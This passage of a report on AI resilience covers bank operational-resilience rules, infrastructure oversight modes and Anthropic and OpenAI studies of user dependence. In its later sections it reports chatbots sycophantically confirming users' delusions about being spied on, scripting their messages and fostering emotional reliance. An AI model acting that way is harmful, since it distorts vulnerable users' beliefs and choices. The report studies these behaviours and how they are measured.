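ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean* draws on more than 50 experts, who could not entirely agree on a definition. Backup teams use the term to mean restoring a system after an agent deletes something, while infrastructure teams use it to mean continuing to operate when a model has an outage or its price rises. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives it an economic meaning, arguing that a country that adopts advanced AI later but suffers fewer costly accidents could gain more from it in the long run.

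Simons and colleagues warn that "resilience" could become an empty buzzword. They also note the objection that the term can shift responsibility from the companies creating a risk to the people expected to adjust to it.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, uses the term for one of its funding programmes. ITPro reported that the foundation had committed $25 billion to societal resilience, but the foundation's site describes that sum as an initial commitment across this programme and another for life sciences and curing diseases. The site's home page gives no separate figure for resilience.

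Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising its first resilience grants, worth more than $130 million. The programme's initial areas are biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The programme therefore funds work on the model itself, which Gandhi and colleagues exclude from their indicators and leave to other assessments. The research on young people is the most relevant to over-reliance because it includes AI's effects on their learning and relationships.

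## Operational resilience rules in banking and critical infrastructure

Indicators and published documents are weak evidence of whether an organisation could keep working through a failure. Financial regulators ask for more under their operational resilience rules, which require a bank to set a limit in advance on disruption to each important service and then test whether it could stay within that limit.

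### How the UK and EU rules work

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of British banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects customers and markets. Both regulators' operational resilience rules took effect on 31 March 2022. The PRA gave firms until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their limits.

A firm starts by identifying its important business services. These are services to people outside the firm that, if disrupted, could threaten the firm, its customers or the financial system. An internal function such as payroll does not count on its own, but it counts as part of any important business service that cannot run without it. The PRA gives the example of a trade that needs clearance from the firm's risk managers. Fraud screening is similar, because a bank cannot safely send payments without it.

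The firm then maps what each service depends on. The FCA's *SYSC 15A Operational resilience*, a chapter of its handbook, requires the map to cover people, processes, technology, facilities and information. These categories are close to the four domains of the resilience matrix, but the map records only which people a service needs, not how well they judge a machine's output.

Next, the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the maximum disruption to the service that it will accept. The tolerance must include a length of time, such as 24 hours, and can include another measure, such as the number of interrupted payments. In one of the PRA's examples, a firm that holds securities for investors judges that disruption would harm customers after six hours and put its own soundness at risk after eight. It can satisfy both regulators by working to the six-hour limit.

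The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of a disruption when they set an impact tolerance. Deployment risk includes likelihood, so the tolerance covers only part of it. But the rule prevents a bank from dismissing an AI failure as improbable, which is useful because nobody has a long enough record to estimate how often a new model will fail.

The last step is to test the service against "severe but plausible" scenarios. The FCA's suggested scenarios include corrupted data, the absence of key people and the loss of a supplier. A test can be a paper exercise, a simulation or a trial on live systems. The firm must fix the weaknesses it finds, and its board must approve a written assessment. The firm is still responsible if an outside supplier causes a failure.

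The EU's equivalent is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), which has applied since January 2025. It starts from the security of the computer systems behind a financial business, whereas the UK rules start from the service. It requires firms to report incidents, test their systems and manage the risks from technology suppliers. Both sets of rules cover an AI system that supports a financial service, though neither was written for AI.

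### The May 2026 statement on frontier AI

On 15 May 2026, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury warned in a joint statement that the most advanced AI models already exceed a skilled human's abilities in cyber operations, and work faster, at greater scale and at lower cost. They want boards to understand the threat, and firms to fix security flaws more quickly, control access to their systems, check third-party software and prepare to recover from an attack.

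The statement concerns attackers' use of AI and does not address wrong answers from a bank's own AI. It creates no new requirements, but Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) treats it as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply the existing ones.

Some of the advice carries its own risks. Faster security updates leave less time to check each one, and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 began with a faulty update. The authorities acknowledge this risk and ask firms to manage it. They also suggest that firms consider AI-enabled defences, which can respond at the speed of an AI-driven attack. A bank that adopts these defences must also map the AI system they rely on and plan for its failure.

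The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) took a similar approach in July in their *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026). The statement puts no new legal duties on AI suppliers, but Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) advises suppliers to take note because it shows what regulators will expect of the suppliers' financial customers.

### The AI Resilience Framework

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) examines a firm's dependence on its own AI. Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, argues that rules on trustworthy AI address whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented, while rules on resilience address whether the service survives when the system fails. A bank could have an excellent model and still be unable to operate without it.

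In many firms, different departments handle the two sets of rules and rarely share records. Shelby infers that many AI systems never appear on the resilience team's map, but does not count them. AI was common enough for this to matter, as about three-quarters of financial firms already used it in a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in November 2024.

Shelby's remedy, the AI Resilience Framework, adds AI to the resilience work that firms already do. It has five steps:

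1. Map each AI system to the important services that rely on it.
2. Classify it by how critical it is and how easily the firm could replace it or work without it.
3. Extend the impact tolerance to cover wrong answers as well as outages.
4. Provide a fallback and practise using it.
5. Add up the firm's dependence on each supplier.

A hypothetical bank shows how the steps work. It handles 500,000 payments a day, and an AI model holds the 1,000 most suspicious for 15 analysts, who can each check 70 a day. About 200 payments a day are fraudulent, averaging £1,000 each, and the model catches 160 of them. Under the bank's impact tolerance, no more than 1,000 payments may wait longer than 24 hours.

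In the first step, the bank adds the fraud model to its map of the payments service. It also has to look for AI it did not knowingly install. Shelby notes that AI often enters through a purchased product, or through a team that adds it to a workflow without telling the people who maintain the map.

In the second step, the bank classifies the model as "substitutable" if another model could replace it in reasonable time, "degradable" if the service could fall back on a simpler method, or "irreducible" if there is no workable alternative. This classification and the model's importance determine which of four tiers the model belongs to. The examples for Tiers 3 and 4 are invented.

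| Tier | Importance and alternatives | Example at the bank | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | High importance, no alternative | Fraud model after the bank has scrapped its old screening rules | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create an alternative |
| **2** | High importance, alternative available | Fraud model with the old rules still maintained | Set limits and rehearse the switch |
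| **3** | Low importance, no alternative | Tool that searches a scanned archive | Monitor it in case it becomes important |
| **4** | Low importance, easy to replace | Tool that drafts meeting notes | Ordinary monitoring |

The bank moved the fraud model from Tier 2 to the more dangerous Tier 1 by scrapping the old rules. The model itself did not change, so no evaluation of it would reveal that decision. Shelby describes a similar risk with a customer-service assistant. The assistant belongs in Tier 2 while the bank has a staffed call centre, but it moves towards Tier 1 if managers cut the staff because it works so well.

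### Wrong answers without an outage

An outage of the fraud model would be obvious within minutes. Shelby is more concerned about "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering on time but its answers get worse. This can happen because the world has changed or a supplier has altered the model.

Suppose fraudsters change their methods, and the number of frauds the model catches falls steadily over 90 days from 160 a day to 100. The model still holds 1,000 payments a day and none of them is late, so the bank is well within its tolerance as measured by time. But 2,700 more frauds have gone through than if the model had kept catching 160 a day, costing £2.7 million.

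In the third step, the bank would decide in advance what level of performance counts as failure. This might be catching fewer than 70% of frauds, or 140 a day. The model would reach that limit after 30 days, when the extra losses were £300,000. But the bank learns of many missed frauds only when customers report them. If reports take a month to arrive, the bank won't know the model has reached the limit until day 60, when the extra losses are £1.2 million.

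There are quicker signals, but each has a weakness. Shelby recommends monitoring changes in a model's input data and testing the model on cases with known answers. Old fraud cases would show whether the model can still detect familiar types of fraud, but not whether it can detect new ones. Rechecking a random sample works poorly because fraud is so rare. Even at the end of the decline, analysts would have to recheck about 5,000 cleared payments to find one missed fraud. Monitoring is harder still if the bank accesses the model through an outside supplier, which may change the version without notice.

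A supervisor could reasonably ask the bank about a failing fraud model under the existing resilience rules. The PRA states that a service that continues with "insufficient integrity" is outside its impact tolerance, and it expects firms to test for this as well as for outages. The FCA's scenarios include the corruption or manipulation of critical data. Shelby's claim that the regime was not designed to detect failures of this kind is therefore a little too strong.

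But these passages are guidance and expectations. The binding rules require every tolerance to include a time limit, but firms only have to consider adding other measures. The PRA also tells firms to set tolerances for a single disruption, regardless of how often disruptions happen. Silent degradation, like the slow decline in the benefits office, consists of thousands of small errors with no clear beginning. A bank could therefore follow the rules and still have no limit on wrong answers.

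Once the bank notices the problem, it has to decide whether to suspend the service. The PRA accepts that suspending a service can do less harm than continuing it with unreliable data. But in this example, stopping all payments would block 499,800 honest ones a day to prevent 60 extra frauds, so the bank needs another way to screen payments.

### A fallback that people can operate

Suppose the bank has kept its old rules, which hold, for example, any large first payment to a new recipient. These rules are cruder than the model and hold 5,000 payments a day instead of 1,000. The 15 analysts can check only 1,050 a day. By the end of the second day, 2,900 of the first day's payments, nearly three times the bank's tolerance, would have waited more than 24 hours. The bank would need 72 analysts to keep up. Narrower rules would shorten the queue but let more fraud through.

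This bank has a fallback in its records, but Shelby calls such a fallback "fictional" and argues that the system should therefore count as irreducible. Human oversight protects a service only if the bank has enough people who can still do the work without the AI and who practise often enough to keep that ability.

Having enough staff is the easiest of these conditions to check. Whether they are able to take over is harder to check, because analysts who have only seen payments selected by the model may lack the practice, like Bainbridge's plant operators. They could be slow or careless with an unsorted queue.

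A live drill would be the most realistic test, but the PRA warns firms not to risk causing the disruption they are preparing for. The bank could instead have its analysts work through copies of a past day's payments with the model switched off. It already knows which of those payments were fraudulent, so it could measure how many frauds the analysts miss as well as how fast they work. Measuring only speed would reward analysts for approving payments without checking them properly.

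The fallback costs money every day but is useful only when the AI fails. Employing seventy-two analysts would be an extravagant precaution against a failure that may last a few hours. Training staff from other departments to step in would be cheaper, but it would work only if the same AI failure did not leave those departments short-handed too.

### Many banks, one supplier

The fifth step concerns suppliers rather than individual systems. Shelby's example is a firm that uses one company's model for customer service, internal tools and checking new customers' documents. The firm might cope with losing any one of these, but a failure at the supplier would stop all of them at once. Shelby recommends building software that lets the firm switch to another supplier's model. This helps only if the second supplier is independent of the first. Two fraud products from different sellers may run on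 the same underlying model or in the same data centre, so the bank has to ask which model and data centre each product uses.

No single bank can see how many others share its supplier. Suppose each of ten banks loses its fraud screening for one day a year. If they use different suppliers, the failures will usually fall on different days, and many customers can pay from an account elsewhere. If all ten use the same supplier, each bank still loses an average of one day a year, but they all fail on the same day. When a firm decides which of its services are important, the FCA lets it consider whether customers could go to another provider, but that option helps little if the other provider has the same outage.

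If ten banks use the same AI model, they can also share its mistakes. A fraudster who discovers a type of payment that the model misses at one bank could use it at all ten. Sharing a large supplier can also help banks, because it may have better security and see more kinds of fraud than a small one. The PRA acknowledges that outsourcing to cloud companies can improve resilience as well as create new risks.

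Outages have already shown how much the financial industry depends on technology providers. A cloud failure in October 2025 affected numerous financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The following month, the EU designated 19 technology companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as critical to its financial sector under DORA. British and European regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing such companies, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

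The UK's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Regulators can gather information from these companies, assess their resilience and enforce special rules on them. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* indicates that more companies could be designated.

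None of the four is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though some also sell access to AI models. The regulators say they aim to prevent disruption from spreading, and it is unclear how far they would pursue a supplier whose model stayed available but got worse.

### Power, water and other infrastructure

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, see a similar dependence forming outside finance. In *Load-Bearing*, they argue that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone is making it safe to rely on. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

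They add two problems that a bank's map might miss. First, AI and infrastructure depend on each other. AI helps to manage the power grid, but its data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid operator could therefore lose its AI tools in a long blackout, just when it needs them to restore power. Second, AI is expected to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in or undo the change.

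The paper contrasts a bank, where a failed model might send someone an unnecessary fraud alert, with a utility, where it might cause a power outage. The contrast is fair for physical harm, but a bank's model can also make the worse error of missing a fraud, which could empty someone's account.

Their main recommendation is that governments and companies act now, applying established practice for introducing risky technology into critical systems before AI is so deeply embedded that changes become too expensive. They believe that the current wave of investment is large enough to pay for these measures, but that the opportunity will not last. The history of utilities and the internet supports this, but it is a single precedent. Acting early also means choosing safeguards before anyone knows which failures will be common.

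To choose well, a government would need to know where infrastructure companies use AI and what would happen if the AI failed. Few governments have that information. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop a way of monitoring this. The researchers are using interviews, surveys and workshops with operators and regulators to study energy and water in detail, with some work on food and telecommunications.

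The framework separates the extent of AI exposure, the sources of fragility, and the maturity of the measures that manage the risk. Two hypothetical water companies show why this helps. The first uses AI in 20 tasks, from forecasting demand to scheduling repairs, but its staff run the works by hand one day a month. The second uses AI only to control its main pumps, but the last operator who could control them manually has retired. The second company has less exposure but a worse source of fragility and no mature safeguard, so ranking the companies by their number of AI uses would be misleading.

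RAND Europe lists several possible sources of fragility, including dependence on a few suppliers, failures that spread between systems, and loss of staff skills, which the national indicators left out. It has not yet settled how it will measure skill loss.

### Four modes of human oversight

A water company that wants people to stay in control has to decide what they should control. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, March 2026) proposes four modes of oversight for AI that acts in the physical world, such as inspection robots and self-steering ships. The table applies them to a hypothetical water-treatment plant.

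| Mode | What people do | Suited to | Example at the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully automated** | Nothing in routine operation | Routine tasks, or those too fast for people | AI adjusts pump speeds every second within fixed limits |
| **Human on the loop** | Watch, and override if necessary | Steady operation and maintenance | AI sets the chlorine dose while an operator monitors it |
| **Human in the loop** | Approve each action before it happens | Decisions with serious consequences | AI proposes switching to another reservoir |
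| **Human in command** | Set goals, limits and rules | Crises and unexpected events | Managers decide which districts keep their supply in a drought |

If the person does nothing, the AI goes ahead in the second mode (on the loop) but waits in the third (in the loop). An operator who has stopped paying attention could therefore let a dangerous chlorine dose continue, but could not switch reservoirs through inaction. The third mode can still fail if the operator approves every proposal without reading it.

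Sharma and Pursiainen say a plant can use several modes at once and move between them as conditions change. For robots that inspect water pipes, they suggest on-the-loop supervision, with approval required when an intervention could affect safety or supply. In hospitals, they would make approval the default.

They argue for limiting autonomy because AI learns from past data and copes badly with events unlike any in it. They acknowledge that people also perform worse in a crisis, because stress and too much information narrow their attention. They recommend exercises, simulator training and systems that show operators only the most relevant alerts. Filtering alerts brings back part of the original problem, since operators then depend on the system to select the right ones.

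Bainbridge's argument about monitoring counts most against the supervisory mode, which Sharma and Pursiainen recommend for steady operation. The modes describe who has authority over a decision, but give little indication of whether that person would notice a mistake.

A safeguard that does not depend on the supervisor's attention would help. International standards guidance discusses placing safety functions that contain no AI around AI-controlled equipment. At the plant, this could be a valve that physically cannot release more than a safe amount of chlorine, however badly the AI and its supervisor perform.

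### Legal force and evidence

Only some of these measures are law, and a measure can be binding without anyone having shown that it works.

| Measure | Legal force in December 2026 | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| UK operational resilience rules | Binding, with guidance attached | Firms must test their own services |
| DORA | Binding | Firms must test their own systems |
| UK oversight of critical suppliers | Binding on four companies since July | Regulators plan to evaluate it |
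| UK statement of May 2026 | Adds no requirements | None |
| AI Resilience Framework | Proposal | Three illustrative examples, no field trial |
| Carnegie recommendations | Proposal | Draw on experience with earlier technologies |
| RAND Europe framework | In development | Workshops with operators form part of the project |
| Four oversight modes | Proposal | None |

For infrastructure, the EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding rule on human oversight. It classifies AI used as a safety component in roads, water, gas, heating or electricity as high-risk, and requires designers to ensure that people with the right training and authority can oversee it. It does not prohibit full automation. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 that these duties will not apply until December 2027. The US Department of Homeland Security published a framework for AI in all 16 infrastructure sectors in November 2024,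 and HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* reports that American and allied agencies added joint guidance in December 2025.

Banking rules require tests of individual firms, which don't show whether the rules work. To find that out, researchers would have to compare how long outages lasted and how many customers they harmed before and after firms had to comply. Even that comparison would miss most of the harm from wrong AI answers, because a bank that never set a limit on errors would have no breach to report.

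British regulators are well placed to find out how common this is. Firms must keep each version of their written assessments for at least six years and give them to the FCA on request. The assessments list every impact tolerance and the reasons for it, so the FCA could count how many firms that use AI in an important service have set any limit on wrong answers.

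## How Anthropic and OpenAI track dependence among users

Companies that run chatbots can observe their users directly because they store what each person asks and what the assistant replies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both searched these records for signs of dependence. Anthropic looked for conversations in which people hand over their judgement to Claude. OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of emotional reliance, which means unhealthy attachment to an AI system or dependence on it for emotional support. The company also built a test of how its models reply to such users.

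### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

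Anthropic illustrates this with the example of a user in a troubled relationship who asks whether their partner is manipulative. If Claude agrees without question, the user's beliefs may become less accurate. If it tells the user to put self-protection before communication, it may displace the user's real values. It might also draft an angry message, which the user sends unchanged and later regrets.

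A transcript rarely shows a person's values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the chance that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They compare this with a visit to a doctor, who knows more than the patient and controls the prescription. The potential for disempowerment is always present, but the patient is not harmed if the doctor acts in their interest.

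The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowerment in themselves but might make it more likely:

- **Authority projection:** treating the assistant as a superior whose guidance is final.
- **Attachment:** forming a strong emotional bond with it, for example as a romantic partner.
- **Reliance and dependency:** needing it to function in daily life.
- **Vulnerability:** being in distress, isolated or in the middle of a major upheaval.

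The researchers do not count loss of skill on its own as disempowerment. They give the example of someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but can still see where they are and go where they want using GPS. A user who can no longer write a difficult letter unaided would not count as disempowered either, provided the assistant's letters expressed what the user meant. However, the navigation example holds only while the GPS is working, and Bainbridge's argument was about what happens when the machine fails.

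### How the classification worked

Anthropic did not want its staff to read private conversations, so the researchers used Clio, a system in which language models read the conversations and people see only summaries. The analysis had four steps.

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical tasks. It also removed those in which the user had malicious aims, because the researchers did not think an assistant should empower such users.
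2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on the three kinds of potential and the four amplifying factors. If the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as regret.
3. The same model wrote a short description of what the user and the assistant did.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group with illustrative phrases instead of verbatim quotations.

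A mild case of action distortion might be a user asking whether to send a message now. In a moderate case, the user repeatedly asks what to do and delegates some significant decisions. In a severe case, the user delegates many decisions in different areas of life.

The researchers compared Opus 4.5's ratings with those of human readers, and more than 95% were within one level. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on the severe cases. The figure is therefore reassuring only if the human readers had many severe cases to rate. The first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or severe rating, so the study probably missed about one in ten of them.

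### How common the patterns were

The table gives approximate rates per conversation. The examples of severe cases are paraphrased from the rating guide.

| | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reality distortion potential** | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| **Value judgement distortion potential** | User trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
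| **Action distortion potential** | User hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| **Vulnerability** | User is in an acute crisis | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| **Attachment** | User has no sense of self without Claude | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| **Reliance and dependency** | User cannot get through the day without Claude | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
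| **Authority projection** | User submits to Claude completely | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

The severe rates are less certain than one might expect from the number of conversations. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe. If Opus 4.5 rated one in ten moderate cases too high, those mistakes could account for more than half of the severe total, and each would still be "within one level" of the right answer. The figures for authority projection are also odd, because severe cases outnumbered moderate ones. Some of the conversations rated as authority projection had the roles reversed, with the user playing the master and Claude the servant. The researchers advise against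 treating the results as precise estimates.

The rate also varies widely by topic. About 40% of the conversations involved software development, and well under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential. For relationships and lifestyle, the rate was roughly 8% in the paper, or 9.5% in the chart accompanying Anthropic's summary. Health and social or cultural topics had rates of around 5% or 6%. A service that people use mainly for personal advice could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude.ai, even with the same model.

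ChatGPT may be closer to that description. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the New York Times obtained an OpenAI document estimating that about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, nearly half of them about relationships and other interpersonal problems. In the document, OpenAI's researchers warned that the advice can inflame emotions.

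### What people did in these conversations

Potential reality distortion rarely came from invented facts. More often, Claude agreed too readily with what the user already believed, or was too certain about something nobody could know, such as what another person was thinking. Some users described ordinary technical glitches and coincidences as evidence that people were spying on them. Claude emphatically agreed, and the users then built more elaborate theories on its answers.

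Action distortion usually involved a complete script. Some users came back dozens of times for the exact wording of romantic messages and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users seldom objected to Claude's advice, but they did so more often in these cases than when they asked for moral verdicts.

Anthropic stresses that these users took an active part and were not passively manipulated. They asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and Claude answered instead of helping them decide for themselves. The company concludes that making its models less sycophantic, or less inclined to flatter and agree, is necessary but would solve only part of the problem. It also recommends teaching users to recognise when they are giving up their own judgement.

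In one group of conversations showing severe reliance, users consulted Claude over 40 to 300 or more exchanges about medical, legal and family matters, and even asked whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of all conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved users whose other sources of support had collapsed. Most involved users who had some support, but with gaps.

These ratings do not establish over-reliance, because someone with no friends nearby and a six-month wait for a therapist may have no better option than Claude. The researchers also say that in an acute crisis, a user's immediate safety should come before their independence.

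Roughly 720 conversations (0.048%) contained evidence of actual distortion of beliefs, and roughly 270 (0.018%) contained evidence of actual distortion of actions. The first figure is about one in ten of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and the second is about one in fifty of those with similar potential for action distortion. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Others sent a message that Claude had drafted and came back to say that it did not sound like them.

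The true rates are probably higher, because the method detects harm only if the user reveals it in the same conversation. Someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the assistant, and someone with a false belief usually doesn't know it is false.

### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. In this sample, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and it rose sharply around June 2025.

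The new models may have contributed to the increase, which began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They are probably not the only cause, because the increase continued gradually over several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have appeared almost at once. Conversations about high-risk topics such as relationships also became more common, but this can't fully explain the increase because the rates rose within those topics as well.

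The users may have changed too. Signs of vulnerability increased considerably, perhaps because people became more comfortable telling Claude about their problems, or because more vulnerable people began rating their conversations. The researchers think it unlikely that people's lives became so much harder within a year.

Better models could make disempowerment potential appear to increase by giving users less to complain about. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 50 have disempowerment potential and 450 are complaints about basic errors. If a better model cuts the complaints to 200 and nothing else changes, the total falls to 750, and the share with disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 6.7%, even though the number of such conversations is still 50.

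Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. The trend is a good reason to keep measuring, but it does not show that Claude became more disempowering or that its users became more dependent. Rating a random sample of conversations every month, using the same model and instructions, would remove the problem of who chooses to give feedback. Anthropic would need to store only the ratings, not the conversations.

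### Why user approval is a poor warning

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. They did so less often than average when a conversation contained signs that the user had acted against their own values or adopted someone else's moral judgement. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings.

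A company that relied on satisfaction scores would therefore miss much of the problem, and might make it worse by training its models to earn higher scores. The researchers tested this possibility with a preference model, which predicts the replies people will prefer and is used to help train assistants. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the one the preference model scored highest. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. Training with this preference model probably would not have made the problem much worse, but it would not have fixed it.

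The high ratings also have a more innocent explanation, which is that people sometimes want to be told what to do. A shy person, for example, may be grateful for the wording of a first message. The researchers accept that deferring to someone else is not always harmful. They also did not know how the same users would have rated a different answer, so they could not tell from the ratings whether users liked the conversations because of the disempowerment potential. The drop in approval among users who expressed regret is more informative, because it suggests that some people change their minds once they see the consequences. A company could learn more by asking users for a second rating a week later.

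### OpenAI's estimate of emotional attachment

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step method. The company defines a type of harm, begins to measure it, asks outside experts to review the definitions, changes the model or the product, and measures again. For emotional reliance, it wrote a guide that distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. The guide also describes good and bad replies.

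OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI called this an initial estimate that might change materially.

OpenAI's estimate calls for caution because a search for something so rare produces many false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some of them to find a useful share of the real cases. Suppose that 1,000 of every million users are attached and the system finds 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 700 of the other 999,000, an error rate of only 0.07%, it flags 1,500 users in all, or 0.15%. This matches OpenAI's published figure, but the true rate would be 0.1%, and nearly half of the people flagged would not be attached. OpenAI did not publish the error rates needed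 to work out how far off its own estimate might be.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. According to a footnote, the categories overlap, so adding the three figures would count some people more than once.

OpenAI's 0.15% is not directly comparable with Anthropic's rate for severe attachment, which was 1 in 1,200, or about 0.08%, because OpenAI counted users in a week and Anthropic counted conversations. Suppose 100,000 people have ten conversations each in a week, and 1 in 1,200 of those conversations, or about 830, shows severe attachment. If each of the 830 comes from a different person, 0.83% of users are affected. If they all come from people who show severe attachment in every conversation, the figure is 0.083%. OpenAI's estimate falls between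 the two, so the published rates do not show which company's users are more attached. The companies also used different definitions.

### OpenAI's test of the model

Conversations that suggest emotional reliance are rare, so OpenAI supplements its measurements of real use by testing its models on more than 1,000 difficult examples. In one published example, a user tells ChatGPT that they like talking to AI more than to real people. The improved model thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to human company, not replace it, and asks what makes talking to people harder.

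OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports how often replies from two versions of GPT-5 followed the company's policy on emotional reliance, as judged by another language model. The version released on 15 August followed the policy in 50.7% of replies, and the version released on 3 October did so in 97.6%.

OpenAI measured the 0.507 after it had released the August version, because the test did not exist at the time of release. Nobody could therefore have cited the low score as a reason to delay the release. The later testing doesn't invalidate the comparison, since OpenAI ran the same test on both versions.

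The choice of conversations matters more. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Such a test will tend to make the old model look bad, and may exaggerate the improvement, because some of the old model's failures would have happened by chance and would not recur.

OpenAI's other results also point to an improvement, but a smaller one. Bad replies fell by about 95% on the test. In real conversations, the company estimated that replies that did not fully meet its standards fell by about 80%. Clinicians who rated replies to 507 difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones than from an older model, GPT-4o, though this figure is not directly comparable because the starting point was different.

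The clinicians' ratings agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases across emotional reliance and the other mental health topics. A score of 0.976 therefore means that the model almost always followed OpenAI's policy, not that experts would approve of nearly every reply. OpenAI used the same kind of guide to train and judge the model, which is a sensible way to teach a policy but cannot show whether the policy is right.

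None of these results shows whether users became less dependent. A reply that suggests seeing friends would pass the test even if the user ignored it and kept talking to ChatGPT for four hours a day.

### System cards in 2026

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes emotional reliance among six areas tested for users under 18, and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. OpenAI trains the model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, and not to encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. It also encourages teenagers to take breaks during long sessions.

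OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with later ones, because its policies, test conversations and grading methods change. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether later models are better or worse by comparing their scores with the 0.976 from October 2025. The under-18 tests use difficult cases, so they do not measure how many teenagers depend on ChatGPT.

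Anthropic tests for different problems before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, reports mental health tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, but gives no separate score for emotional reliance. In the disordered eating tests, reviewers noticed that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessor to promise to always be available or to present itself as a confidant. Anthropic considers this an improvement because it may encourage users to look for other support. As part of its work on user wellbeing, Anthropic also tests for sycophancy, which was the most common cause of reality distortion potential in the December study.

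One result in the same system card shows how much a model's behavior can depend on the product around it. In longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time without added instructions and 94% of the time with the standard instructions Anthropic uses on Claude.ai. The sample was small, with margins of error of 14 and 7 percentage points respectively, but the difference is large. A company that builds a companion app on the same model and omits those instructions could expose its users to much higher risk.

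In these tests, another Claude model plays the user, following a description written by policy experts. This lets Anthropic repeat the test on every new model without putting a vulnerable person at risk. But a simulated user cannot become dependent or neglect friends. Anthropic acknowledges that its wider automated audit, which also uses simulated users, has limited coverage of very long conversations. Some of the severe reliance in the December study appeared in conversations with hundreds of exchanges.

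### User behaviour and model behaviour

The two companies' methods answer different questions, although OpenAI also classifies real conversations.

| | Anthropic's December study | OpenAI's estimate | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
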